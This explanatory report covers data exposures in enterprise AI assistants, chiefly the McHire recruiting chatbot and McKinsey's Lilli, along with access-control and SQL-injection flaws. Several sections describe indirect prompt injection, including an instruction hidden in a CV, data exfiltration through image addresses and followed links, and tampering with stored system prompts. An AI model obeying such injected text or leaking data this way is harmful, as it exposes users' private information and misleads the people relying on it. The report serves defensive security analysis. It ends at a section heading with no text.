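# Security incidents in enterprise AI assistants caused by application and access-control flaws

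## How an enterprise assistant handles a request and where its access checks sit

An enterprise AI assistant is a chatbot or agent, built on a language model, that a company connects to its data and runs for its customers or staff. Some talk to job applicants or shoppers on a public website. Others work inside a company's office software and read mail, files and sales records for employees. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers, and in some cases thieves, found ways to get data out of these assistants. Some methods worked through the language model. Others relied on kinds of flaws that web developers have known about for decades, such as a weak password, an internet address that required no login, or a record number that anyone could change.

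Any account of such an incident is easier to interpret if the reader distinguishes exposure, which means that unauthorised people could reach data, whether or not anyone did, from confirmed access, which means there is evidence that an unauthorised person did reach it.

Following one request is the easiest way to see where the flaws occur. For example, when an account manager at a freight company asks the assistant to summarize a client's account, her request starts on a web page, passes a login, and reaches an API (application programming interface), the set of addresses at which a program takes requests from other programs. The server behind the API loads her earlier messages from a chat database, searches an index of company documents, passes what it finds to the model, and may call other services before returning an answer. Products differ in the details, but Microsoft describes a similar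 order for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Copilot gathers relevant material from the user's company's data, adds it to the prompt, sends the prompt to the model, then returns the answer and stores the exchange.

### From the web page to the API

Access checks work only if they run on the company's servers, because users can bypass restrictions in the web page. The page may hide a button or show the account manager only her own clients, but anyone who can load it can also use ordinary developer tools to send requests directly to the server.

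Authentication happens at login and means checking who is making a request. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a person proving possession and control of something bound to the account, such as a password or a security key. Multi-factor authentication requires more than one type of proof, such as something the person knows and something they have. If the login is weak, a stranger can get in with one guessed or default password, and every later check then treats the stranger as the employee whose account was taken.

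So that users don't have to enter a password at every click, the server issues an access token after login, a string that allows use of a service on a user's or application's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets the internet standard for "bearer" tokens, which any party in possession of one can use. Someone who steals a valid token can therefore use the service without logging in or passing the second-factor check. The server should reject tokens that have expired or that belong to a different service, and the company should be able to cancel tokens. Otherwise a stolen token keeps working long after the theft.

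The API has to check the token at every one of its addresses. It also has to check whether the person or program identified by the token is allowed to perform the requested action, which is called authorisation. Developers can get the first check right and forget the second, which can let a user with a valid token reach another user's data. They can also leave an address with no check at all, and ordinary use will not reveal the mistake, because the company's own web page always sends a token whether or not the server checks it.

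### The chat database

The server now loads the conversation by its number. In an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), the server does not check who owns a record, so a user can get someone else's record by changing the identifier in a request. The account manager changes 1041 to 1042 and reads a colleague's chat. MITRE's *CWE-639*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of weakness types, notes that the attacker is usually a user who has logged in properly. It recommends checking on every data access that the user may have the record. It also suggests making the numbers hard to guess, which slows an attacker down, but a server that skips the ownership check will still give the record to anyone who learns its number.

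SQL injection is another way to attack the same database. Programs send commands to most business databases in a language called SQL, and SQL injection is a flaw that lets text from a request become part of a command. For example, if a program pastes whatever a user types into a client search box straight into its command, a "name" that contains a piece of SQL can make the database return every client instead of one. The standard fix is the parameterised query, described in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes much of the working guidance on web security. The developer fixes the whole command first and passes the user's text in afterwards, so the database treats that text as a value to look up, even if it contains SQL.

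A parameterised query does not prevent IDOR. MITRE gives the example of a program that looks up invoices. Its query is safe from injection and its screen lists only the customer's own invoices, but it will return anybody's invoice to a person who supplies the number. The database then runs a valid query that the customer had no right to make. Such failures are not rare. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* lists broken access control, the category to which MITRE assigns IDOR, first among OWASP's risks for web applications.

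### Retrieval, the model and the answer

Next the system looks for material about the client. This step, called retrieval, fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input before it answers. Two boundaries apply. The first is between tenants, which are customers' separate areas within a shared cloud service. Two law firms may use the same assistant, but neither should be able to find the other's files. The second is between colleagues within a tenant. Microsoft says that Copilot can refer only to work content the user already has permission to see, and that being inside a company's tenant does not give it access to the whole tenant. If retrieval doesn't check the user's permissions, a question about a client's discount may bring back a salary file. Even a sound check applies the company's permissions as they are set, including any mistakes. If someone left a folder open to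 all staff in 2019, the assistant is allowed to search it, and will do so far more thoroughly than an employee would.

These checks have to happen before the text reaches the model, because the model performs none itself. Its input contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the account manager's question, her earlier messages and the retrieved documents. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all of this is joined into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. An operator can write in the system prompt that the model must not reveal a certain document, but that instruction is only a request and does not control access.

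To add the client's unpaid bills, the assistant may call the billing system through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another service, such as mail, Slack or GitHub. The connector presents a token to the billing system. If the token carries the account manager's own rights, the billing system can refuse requests for data she may not see. If the company has instead given the assistant one powerful account shared by all employees, the billing system can identify only the assistant as the caller. The assistant's own server then has to apply each employee's limits. If it does not, every employee can use the assistant to do anything the shared account allows.

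In the last step, the browser displays the answer as text, links and pictures. To show a picture, it must request the file from whatever address the answer contains. If that address belongs to an attacker and has client data written into it, the request sends the data to the attacker. Any path by which data leaves the system for an attacker is called an exfiltration route. To block this one, software that the model's output cannot alter should check each address against an approved list.

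### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection exploits that single sequence of text. In direct prompt injection, the user types something meant to override the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the assistant reads, such as an email or a form entry, and the model follows them. This attacker may have no account and no access to the assistant, and only needs to place text where the assistant will read it.

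If the assistant has only the account manager's own access rights, she gains little from direct injection, because she could have opened the same records herself. Direct injection becomes serious when the assistant can access data that the user can't, as with a public chatbot that has access to a table of all customers. Terminology varies. Willison uses "prompt injection" only for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls direct trickery "jailbreaking". He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the whole problem as a chatbot saying something embarrassing.

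He named the attack after SQL injection, and in both attacks something supplied as data ends up acting as an instruction. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns against relying on this similarity. His example is a recruiter's system in which the operator instructs a model to score whether each CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction.

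A database distinguishes the command it carries out from the values it stores or looks up, so a parameterised query can keep the two apart. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's text, mark outside material as data, or scan that material for suspicious phrases, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

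His history of the older flaw, SQL injection, is perhaps a little optimistic. He says it peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, while OWASP calls it very common. They disagree about how many developers apply the fix, but nobody disputes that it works.

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which sells the product tested. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, with 72 scenarios of indirect injection. In August 2026 it reported that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in a mode where software, not the user, approves each action. Willison relays the figures and asks for independent confirmation, which seems right. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would fit a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence, and attempts drawn from 72 scenarios are not fully independent.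 Attackers can also use scenarios that the test didn't include. The test does show that models have become much harder to fool, but it covered a programmer's tool, so it is weak evidence about assistants that read a sales team's mail through older or cheaper models.

### The confused deputy

What an injected instruction can do depends on the authority of the program that follows it. The theory behind this predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output.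 He did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's example, the fault arose because a compiler had authority from both its user and its operators but no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. He also observed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody later granted the compiler a new permission. A company does much the same thing when it adds a connector to an assistant that previously only summarised incoming mail, even though the mail-reading code stays the same.

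An assistant can be a confused deputy in two ways. If it has one powerful account, it may fetch records for an employee who has no right to them. Limiting each request to the signed-in user's permissions prevents this. That limit does not help when an outsider's email instructs the assistant to fetch records the employee is allowed to see, because the attacker is then using the employee's own permissions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes a vulnerability of this second kind in Copilot. The security firm Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it.

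Hardy's preferred fix for the confused deputy was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would then write the user's output only through a reference the user had supplied. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that any comparable fix exists for it. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the model's input can use any tool the model can call. That assumption leads to designs that use fixed rules to limit an assistant's tools while it handles outside content.

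### Three conditions for data theft

Willison traces the danger to three capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out, but this kind of theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of them.

Companies buy assistants to work with private data, and a mailbox or web form exposes them to untrusted content, so the easiest capability to restrict is sending data out. In June 2025 Willison listed fourteen products in which he had seen the attack since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He reported that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the assistant's means of sending data out. The models still followed instructions in the content they read.

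The routes by which data can leave an assistant can be hard to spot. Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that came from the user, its search tool or an earlier page, so it could not compose an address containing private data. According to Willison, Ayush Paul published a way around this rule in July 2026. He built a site whose pages offered links for each letter of the alphabet, and the order in which the assistant followed them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said that it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool that fetches pages from following links inside them.

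Human approval is also a weak barrier. In an Anthropic study that Willison also relays, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated alternative, but the result is plausible, since people often click through repeated warnings.

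The three conditions cover only data theft through the model. An injected instruction to delete a client's record or change a bank account number can do harm without a way to send data out. An attacker can also read other people's chats by trying record numbers in sequence, which requires no injection and may not run the model at all.

### Why ordinary flaws cost more here

A missing access check can expose more in an assistant than in a single-purpose application such as a holiday-booking system, because companies build assistants to reach a lot of data. According to Microsoft, the material Copilot draws on for a single user includes emails, chats and documents. An intruder who takes over such an account can ask in plain English for the contracts or the passwords instead of opening folders one by one. Stored connector tokens extend the damage to other services, whose logs may show only what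 looks like normal assistant activity.

The chat database is worth stealing. Copilot saves each prompt and answer in the user's chat history, and other assistants need a similar store to let users continue a conversation the next day. People put things into a chat that they would leave out of a filed report, such as a half-formed plan to drop a supplier, a draft warning to an employee, or a job applicant's account of an illness. If the application looks up chats by record number without checking that the requester is allowed to see them, an intruder can read all of this, including text copied from documents the intruder could not open directly.

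An assistant's behaviour also depends partly on its system prompt, which is a set of instructions written in prose. The rules of conventional software sit in program code, which developers usually review before release, but an operator may keep a system prompt in a database row or a settings page field so that staff can reword it without a new release. Anyone who can write to that row can change what the assistant tells every user and what it refuses, without changing any program file. David C notes that SQL injection can let an attacker modify a database as well as read it. If the chat history and the system prompt share a database, and the application's account may write to both tables, an attacker can use an injection flaw in an obscure search box to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

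## The default password and unchecked record numbers behind McDonald's hiring chatbot

In June 2025, two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, obtained strangers' personal details from McHire, the chatbot platform McDonald's restaurants use to recruit staff. After prompt injection failed, they guessed a password and exploited an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a flaw in which a system doesn't check whether users are allowed to see the record numbers they request.

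Paradox.ai built and runs McHire, whose chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' contact details and shift preferences, checks basic requirements such as minimum age, and books interviews. According to The Josh Bersin Company's *McDonald's Uses an AI Solution to Make Recruiting Quicker Than Quick Service* (2021), a case study hosted on Paradox.ai's site, McDonald's corporate office developed McHire with Paradox.ai and launched it in autumn 2019. McDonald's-owned restaurants, about 5% of those in the United States, must use it. Franchisees, the independent businesses that own the other 95%, can choose whether to use it, and by 2021 about 90% of franchises worldwide had chosen to. An applicant therefore often uses Paradox.ai's chatbot, under the McDonald's brand, to apply for a job with an independent franchisee.

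### From a job application to other people's records

Carroll and Curry describe the incident in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on Carroll's website. They had seen complaints on Reddit that Olivia gave nonsensical answers, so they applied for a job at their local McDonald's. Olivia took their details and directed them to a personality test. The application then stalled, apparently waiting for a human. They next tried to inject instructions into the chat, but the bot seemed to pick from a list of preset replies. They don't say what they typed or how long they tried, so their failure is weak evidence that Olivia could resist a determined attacker.

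Next they looked at the page where restaurant owners log in. The page directed McDonald's users to single sign-on, a central login that an employer runs for many applications, but it also had a smaller link for Paradox.ai staff. They followed that link and entered 123456 as both the username and password. This logged them in as the administrator of a test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox.ai.

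The researchers applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and opened their own conversation to see how the manager's side worked. The page fetched the applicant's details from an internal API by record number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they tried a lower number, the server sent them a real applicant's details.

According to Carroll and Curry, the API returned each applicant's name, email address, phone number, home address, application progress and everything they had entered in the application forms. It also returned an access token that let anyone holding it log in to the applicant's side of McHire as that person and read the raw chat.

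### What each flaw gave on its own

The password alone gave the researchers access only to a test restaurant and the names of some Paradox.ai employees, and they write that they had not yet demonstrated any real harm. It was useful mainly because it let them see how the manager's pages worked and notice the API.

Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account and access to any applicant inbox could have used the IDOR to retrieve the same data, without the default password. A manager at one franchise could therefore have used a legitimate account to read the details of people who had applied to every other franchise. The designers can't have intended this, since The Josh Bersin Company describes McHire as giving McDonald's and its franchisees access to their "respective" data.

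The scale of the exposure came from the missing ownership check (the IDOR). If Paradox.ai had fixed that flaw alone, anyone who guessed the password would, judging by the researchers' account, have found only a test restaurant and some fake applications. Fixing only the password would have left the applicants' records open to any outsider who stole a manager's login from one of the thousands of restaurants on the platform. Several summaries miss the role of the ownership check, including the OECD's *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, which attributes the flaw to weak credentials.

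The test restaurant was also part of the live system, a less noticed weakness. The researchers' test application received a number in the same sequence as real ones, which suggests that Paradox.ai stored test and live records together. If Paradox.ai had run its tests in a separate copy of the system with invented applicants, its forgotten account could not have led to anyone's real data.

Some reports also misdescribe the API. Kurt Knutsson, a consumer-technology columnist for Fox News, calls it "unauthenticated", which would mean that it answered people who had not logged in. The researchers and Paradox.ai both describe a flaw that a logged-in user could exploit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory with two US agencies, attributes IDOR to inadequate authentication and authorisation checks, but by both parties' accounts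 McHire's failure was in authorisation.

### What the 64 million counts

The figure of 64 million comes from the record number. Carroll and Curry call it the number of job applications in their title and the number of applicants in their text. *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data*, a summary from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), says up to 64 million applications. The figure is not a count of people, because someone who applies to three restaurants, or tries again a year later, presumably gets a new record each time. No one has shown that the numbering started at one and had no gaps, either.

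Paradox.ai objects to calling the records "applications". Its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that the researchers briefly had access to a system containing all chat interactions, and that most of these records contained no personal information and were not tied to a candidate. That may well be true, since people can open a chat and leave without giving any details, but the company doesn't say how large the majority was. The number of records with personal information would be about 640,000 if the majority was 99%, and more than 31 million if it was 51%.

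McDonald's and its franchisees hired about 2.1 million people a year worldwide, according to The Josh Bersin Company, so 64 million records in under six years works out at roughly five for each hire. That ratio is plausible whether the records were all applications or included some abandoned chats.

The records that the researchers downloaded also don't show what share of all records contained personal information. Paradox.ai says there were seven, five of which contained the names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of candidates in the United States. That sample is too small to disprove the claim that most records were empty. Even if exactly half of all records contained personal information, a random draw of seven would include at least five such records about 23% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers started from the number of their own new application.

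Paradox.ai's own count of five people is the best available figure for confirmed access. The company says that only the researchers saw these people's information, citing records that show nobody else had logged into the test account since 2019. The records are decent evidence about that account, but they can't rule out misuse of the IDOR through another one. Ruling that out would require searching the API's logs for users who had fetched other restaurants' applicants. Knutsson writes that Paradox.ai's investigation found no sign of large-scale copying, but the company's statement doesn't mention such a search or say how long the API flaw had existed.

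Paradox.ai also stresses that no candidate information leaked online, and SecurityWeek changed the title of *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* to reflect this. No published evidence contradicts the company. But the data was exposed, and the difference between an exposure and a leak matters for breach notification. The company adds that Social Security numbers and similar fields stayed protected, which the researchers never disputed, but it doesn't mention the applicants' login tokens.

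### From the report to the fix

Carroll and Curry could find no public contact for reporting a flaw, so they emailed people more or less at random. They complain that Paradox.ai used its security page only to assure visitors that they did not need to worry about security.

According to their log, the researchers reported the issues to both companies at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June 2025. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later and asked for technical details. By 7:31 pm the password no longer worked. The researchers asked for an update on the evening of 1 July, and at 10:18 pm Paradox.ai confirmed that it had resolved both issues.

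Paradox.ai says it revoked the credentials and patched the API within a few hours, and McDonald's says the repair was made on the day of the report. Both statements fit the log if Paradox.ai applied the patch on the first evening and confirmed it a day later. But the log gives an early time only for the password fix, and the IDOR was the more serious flaw. Paradox.ai has not described its patch. The usual ownership check would confirm that the application had been sent to the manager's own restaurant. There is also no obvious reason for the API's reply to include an applicant's login token.

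Paradox.ai promised a public address for security reports and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Knutsson lists both as done. *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, in Communications of the ACM, says that no such initiative had been announced or was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Paradox.ai's own post, which announces both and gives the address.

### Who should have caught it

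McDonald's blamed its supplier, Paradox.ai. In a statement quoted by Knutsson, it called the flaw an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider" and said it had ordered Paradox.ai to fix it. Paradox.ai accepted the blame, saying, "We take responsibility for this issue. Full stop." Some commentators still blamed McDonald's. Schneier on Security's *Poor Password Choices* (2025) said McDonald's had chosen the password, although the account belonged to Paradox.ai.

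Experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM assign responsibility for default passwords in different ways. Adam Pilton of the security firm Heimdal says that vendor and customer are typically both responsible, and that problems start when each assumes the other has dealt with them. Temi Adebambo, head of security at Microsoft Gaming, describes contractors who install a system with its default password and expect the customer to change it at handover. That failure is common, but it doesn't describe McHire well, because Paradox.ai's staff used this account, through their own login link, on a system that Paradox.ai never handed over. McDonald's may not have known that the account existed.

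Tony Smales of the consultancy ThinOps says Paradox.ai, which processed the data, had the first duty of care. He also says McDonald's, as the "data controller" under US state privacy laws (roughly, the company on whose behalf the data is collected), should have demanded proof before launch that no default credentials remained. He still assigns the failure itself to Paradox.ai, because the account was outside McDonald's single sign-on.

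His division seems right for the password. The proof he wants would not have helped with the IDOR, though, since a vendor can truthfully certify that it has no default passwords while its API gives every restaurant's applicant records to every other restaurant. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, addressed the joint advisory on IDOR to organisations that use web applications as well as those that build them. McDonald's could have tested for the flaw fairly easily by logging in as a manager at one restaurant and requesting an applicant's record from another. In its statement, McDonald's did not mention testing McHire itself. Neither company mentioned the franchisees, who were the prospective employers of many of these applicants and individually had little power to demand anything from Paradox.ai.

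### Stolen staff passwords and the audits

Paradox.ai presented the incident as limited to a single client and an old test account. But on 17 July the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, Krebs on Security (2025), that malware had copied hundreds of passwords from the computer of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam in late June. He based this on stolen password data from several breach-tracking services. Most of the passwords were weak, and many were the same base password with a different ending.

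At one point the developer used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Krebs notes that a modern cracking system can try all ten million seven-digit combinations almost instantly. A login page that limits guesses would slow such an attack, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the password, and because the developer reused it, one theft would give access to several clients' accounts.

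The stolen data also included the developer's login for Paradox.ai's single sign-on system and a cookie with an expiry date in December 2025. A browser keeps such a cookie after login, and a thief may be able to use it as an access token unless the server has cancelled it. Krebs found that someone had apparently offered remote access to the infected computer for sale. He also found a similar infection from late 2024 on another Vietnamese employee's computer, which exposed credentials for GitHub, where developers store code.

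Paradox.ai confirmed the June infection. It told Krebs that the computer was the developer's personal device, that it had learned of the theft soon afterwards, and that few of the passwords still worked. It said most of them were on the device only because the developer had moved the contents of a password manager from an old machine. It also said it had required single sign-on with multi-factor authentication since 2020. Krebs reports no evidence that anyone used the stolen logins to reach applicants' data, and Carroll and Curry gained access without them. Still, his findings make it harder to treat the password 123456 as an isolated lapse.

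In February 2019, Paradox.ai announced that it met two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. When Krebs asked how it had passed the audits, the company replied that it had not held contractors to its internal standards at the time, and that this had since changed. That might explain a contractor's weak password in 2019, but not why the account still existed in 2025, or why it accepted a password alone five years after the company had made single sign-on compulsory.

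The nature of the audits probably explains part of it. *Paradox Receives ISO 27001 And SOC 2 Type II Security Certifications*, the company's announcement, describes the first as certifying a system for managing information security and the second as reporting an outside audit of whether the company keeps to a set of principles. Auditors of this kind largely check procedures and samples of records, and a forgotten account is unlikely to be in the sample. But Ermis Catevatis, a security architect at Hiring Branch, which also sells AI hiring tools, told Communications of the ACM that both frameworks outline the processes missing at McHire, such as regular reviews of who still needs access and automatic locking of unused accounts.

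Penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems, should have had a better chance of finding the IDOR, but Paradox.ai concedes that none of its tests did. An IDOR is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks, and the tester has to notice that a normal-looking record belongs to somebody else. Carroll and Curry found the flaw during what they call a cursory review of a few hours.

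## The unprotected API and SQL injection in McKinsey's internal assistant Lilli

CodeWall, a security start-up, says it needed no password to get into Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall's AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and send its own requests, found addresses in Lilli's API that accepted requests from anyone. At one of them it used SQL injection to reach the assistant's database. McKinsey confirms that Lilli had a vulnerability and says it fixed the flaw within hours. The two companies' accounts do not establish how much data the agent could reach or how much it read.

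McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and consultants use it to search the firm's past research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. McKinsey has said publicly that 72% of the firm was active on Lilli and that it handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, according to *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* by D'Angelo, a co-founder of the security vendor Promptfoo.

### From public documentation to live data

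Almost everything known about the attack comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March. CodeWall sells automated attacks that companies use to test their own systems, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that the hack also serves as advertising for CodeWall.

CodeWall says it gave the agent a domain name and no login. The agent first found Lilli's API documentation on the open internet. Such documentation tells developers which addresses (endpoints) an API has and what each one expects, so the agent had much less to guess. It listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require authentication.

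One of the 22 endpoints saved users' search queries to the database. It had no need to return anyone's records, but the server built its database command partly from text in the request. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated field names it had sent, which suggested that the names had become part of the command. Across fifteen attempts, it used the errors to work out how the command was built, until the database returned live data.

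CodeWall says the agent then combined the injection with an insecure direct object reference, the same type of flaw found in McHire, to read individual employees' search histories. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database.

### Why protecting the values was not enough

Lilli's developers had used the standard defence against SQL injection, the parameterised query, but only for half of what the request contained. The request was in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Suppose a library's search page sends two pairs: "title" with the value "Emma", and "year" with the value 1815. The server might save the search with a command of this shape:

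> Add a row to the list of searches. Columns: title, year. Values: [slot 1], [slot 2].

The slots protect the command from whatever a visitor types as a title or year, but only if the developer wrote the rest of the command. If the server copies the field names "title" and "year" from the request, the sender has written part of the command. A field name that contains SQL changes what the command does before the database fills any slot.

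Slots would not work for column names, because a database cannot plan how to run a command until it has those names. D'Angelo notes that the same limit applies to table names and sort order. The remedy is an allow-list, one of OWASP's primary defences. The server compares each name with a list written into the program and rejects any that are not on it. The library's list would have two entries.

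Reviewers can easily miss this mistake because the code contains a parameterised query. Developers may also forget that users can alter field names, since the company's own page always sends the same ones. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, writes that most security tools test field values but not field names. CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used scanner, failed to find the flaw in Lilli.

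Developers outside McKinsey have made the same mistake. *CVE-2024-42005 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes SQL injection through a crafted JSON field name in Django, a popular framework for building web applications.

### The size of the claim

CodeWall says the agent had access to 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also lists 384,000 AI assistants, 94,000 workspaces, and 95 configurations containing system prompts and model settings. Its post includes no screenshots or samples of the data and no record of the queries. Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but says it is unclear whether the agent retrieved these records, inferred their number from the database's statistics, or did something in between.

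The agent almost certainly did not copy all the messages. Copying them in two hours would have meant fetching about 6,500 every second, whereas a single query can count the rows in a database. CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope, which also suggests that the agent counted the messages instead. CodeWall said the messages concerned strategy, client engagements and mergers, but this describes what McKinsey's staff use Lilli for and doesn't show that anyone read the messages.

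The count of 46.5 million messages is somewhat high but plausible. At 500,000 prompts a month for two and a half years, staff would have sent 15 million prompts and received as many answers, for a total of 30 million messages. The database could hold more than that because McKinsey's monthly figure was a minimum, and a chat database may also record steps that users never see.

The 57,000 accounts may not all belong to current employees. CodeWall describes them as every employee on the platform, but it puts McKinsey's workforce at a little over 43,000. The others may belong to former staff or contractors, or may be test accounts.

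Another reason to treat the figures carefully is that a language model may have both produced and described them. On Hacker News, a commenter who identified himself as CodeWall's founder said that a model had written most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. The figures may still be correct, but CodeWall doesn't say whether a person checked them against the database.

### Files or only their names

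CodeWall's post reports 728,000 files, including 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets. It says that the file names alone were sensitive and mentions a direct download address, but it does not say that the agent opened any of the files.

The Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports the claim more narrowly, as access to a list of 728,000 file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the company stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, also concludes that CodeWall's evidence covers file names and download paths, but not the files' contents.

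The download addresses in Lilli's database could have given access to the files if the storage server did not check who was requesting them, or if the addresses included temporary access credentials. Otherwise, they would have shown only where the files were stored. Neither company has said which kind of address the database held. The published evidence therefore shows that the file names were accessible, but does not establish whether the contents were. File names alone can be damaging at a consulting firm, since they may reveal that one company is considering buying another.

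Text from the documents may also have been stored outside the original files. An assistant like Lilli cuts documents into short passages to make them searchable, and CodeWall says the agent found 3.68 million of these, along with the storage paths of the originals. If the passages included their text, much of the firm's research was readable even without access to the original files. McKinsey has not addressed this publicly. An anonymous Hacker News commenter who claimed to know the material said it was heavily sanitised and that the chats were far more sensitive, but nobody has verified this.

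Many secondary accounts omit these distinctions. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) says the agent gained access to 728,000 "confidential files". OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, correctly refers to file names but adds that no client data was compromised, which goes further than McKinsey's own statement.

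### Rewriting the assistant's instructions

CodeWall's most serious claim is that McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database, and that an attacker could have changed them through the SQL injection. If so, one database command could have altered Lilli's answers for all its users without any change to the program's code.

An attacker could use this in ways that are hard to notice. For example, they might add a line to the prompt telling the model to play down a certain kind of risk when it assesses an acquisition. Consultants would get fluent answers with the usual citations, from a tool their employer had told them to use. CodeWall also suggests that an attacker could make the model include confidential details in its answers, hoping consultants would paste them into documents for clients. That seems less reliable, since someone would have to miss the details and then send them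 to the right outsider.

CodeWall adds that an altered prompt could make Lilli ignore access controls. This would work only for rules that McKinsey had written into the prompt, not for permissions that the server checks. But D'Angelo notes that companies may also keep retrieval settings in an editable database, and that an attacker who can change these settings can influence which documents the model receives.

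CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong. Kiledjian replies that detection depends on whether the company logs database changes and keeps versions of its configuration. If McKinsey did neither, it would have had no reliable copy to compare the prompts with, but CodeWall doesn't say how it could know whether that was the case.

Whether the agent could have changed the prompts is also less certain than most reports imply. An attacker who can inject text into a command that saves searches can change another table only if the application's database account has permission to write there and the software accepts the altered command. Choda observes that a separate account for the search endpoint, without write access to the prompts, would have limited the damage even with the injection flaw in place. CodeWall says it had full write access but has published no proof,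 and it doesn't say that it changed any prompt. The widely repeated figure of 95 writable system prompts is also slightly overstated, because 95 is CodeWall's count of configurations, which include model settings.

Still, CodeWall's description alone is reason to take the risk seriously. After a data theft, a company can at least try to list what the thief took, but if its assistant has been giving altered advice, it would also have to find the decisions that relied on that advice. The Wharton commentary recommends that, after any such incident, companies ask whether someone changed the model's behaviour and whether earlier answers need rechecking.

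### McKinsey's reply and the evidence on each side

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) says that a security researcher alerted the company to a vulnerability and that McKinsey fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation supported by an outside forensic firm found no evidence that the researcher "or any other unauthorized third party" had accessed client data or confidential client information.

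McKinsey's account is compatible with most of CodeWall's claims, because CodeWall mainly describes what its agent could have accessed, while McKinsey describes what investigators found had been accessed. Kiledjian makes this point and concludes that both could be right.

McKinsey's statement also covers only clients and doesn't mention employees' accounts, their search histories, the firm's own research or the system prompts. CodeWall says the agent saw a real employee identifier and read search histories. If true, this means the agent actually accessed staff data, which McKinsey has neither confirmed nor denied. CodeWall's claim may conflict with McKinsey's statement, because a consultant's searches may well name a client, but CodeWall has not said what the histories contained.

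McKinsey has not named the forensic firm, published its report, or said how far back the investigation went. A finding of "no evidence" also depends on what the logs recorded. The period investigated matters because CodeWall says Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and other people could in principle have found the same endpoints in that time. The anonymous Hacker News commenter claimed that Lilli had been reachable only from inside McKinsey's network about a year earlier. If so, the public exposure was shorter, but the comment is weak evidence and McKinsey has not said when the public exposure began.

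The existence of a serious flaw is well supported because McKinsey has confirmed it. CodeWall is the only source for the exact attack route and the totals, and McKinsey is the only source for the claim that no client data was stolen. Choda's review, updated on 29 September 2026, found no report of anyone other than CodeWall exploiting the flaw.

### From discovery to publication

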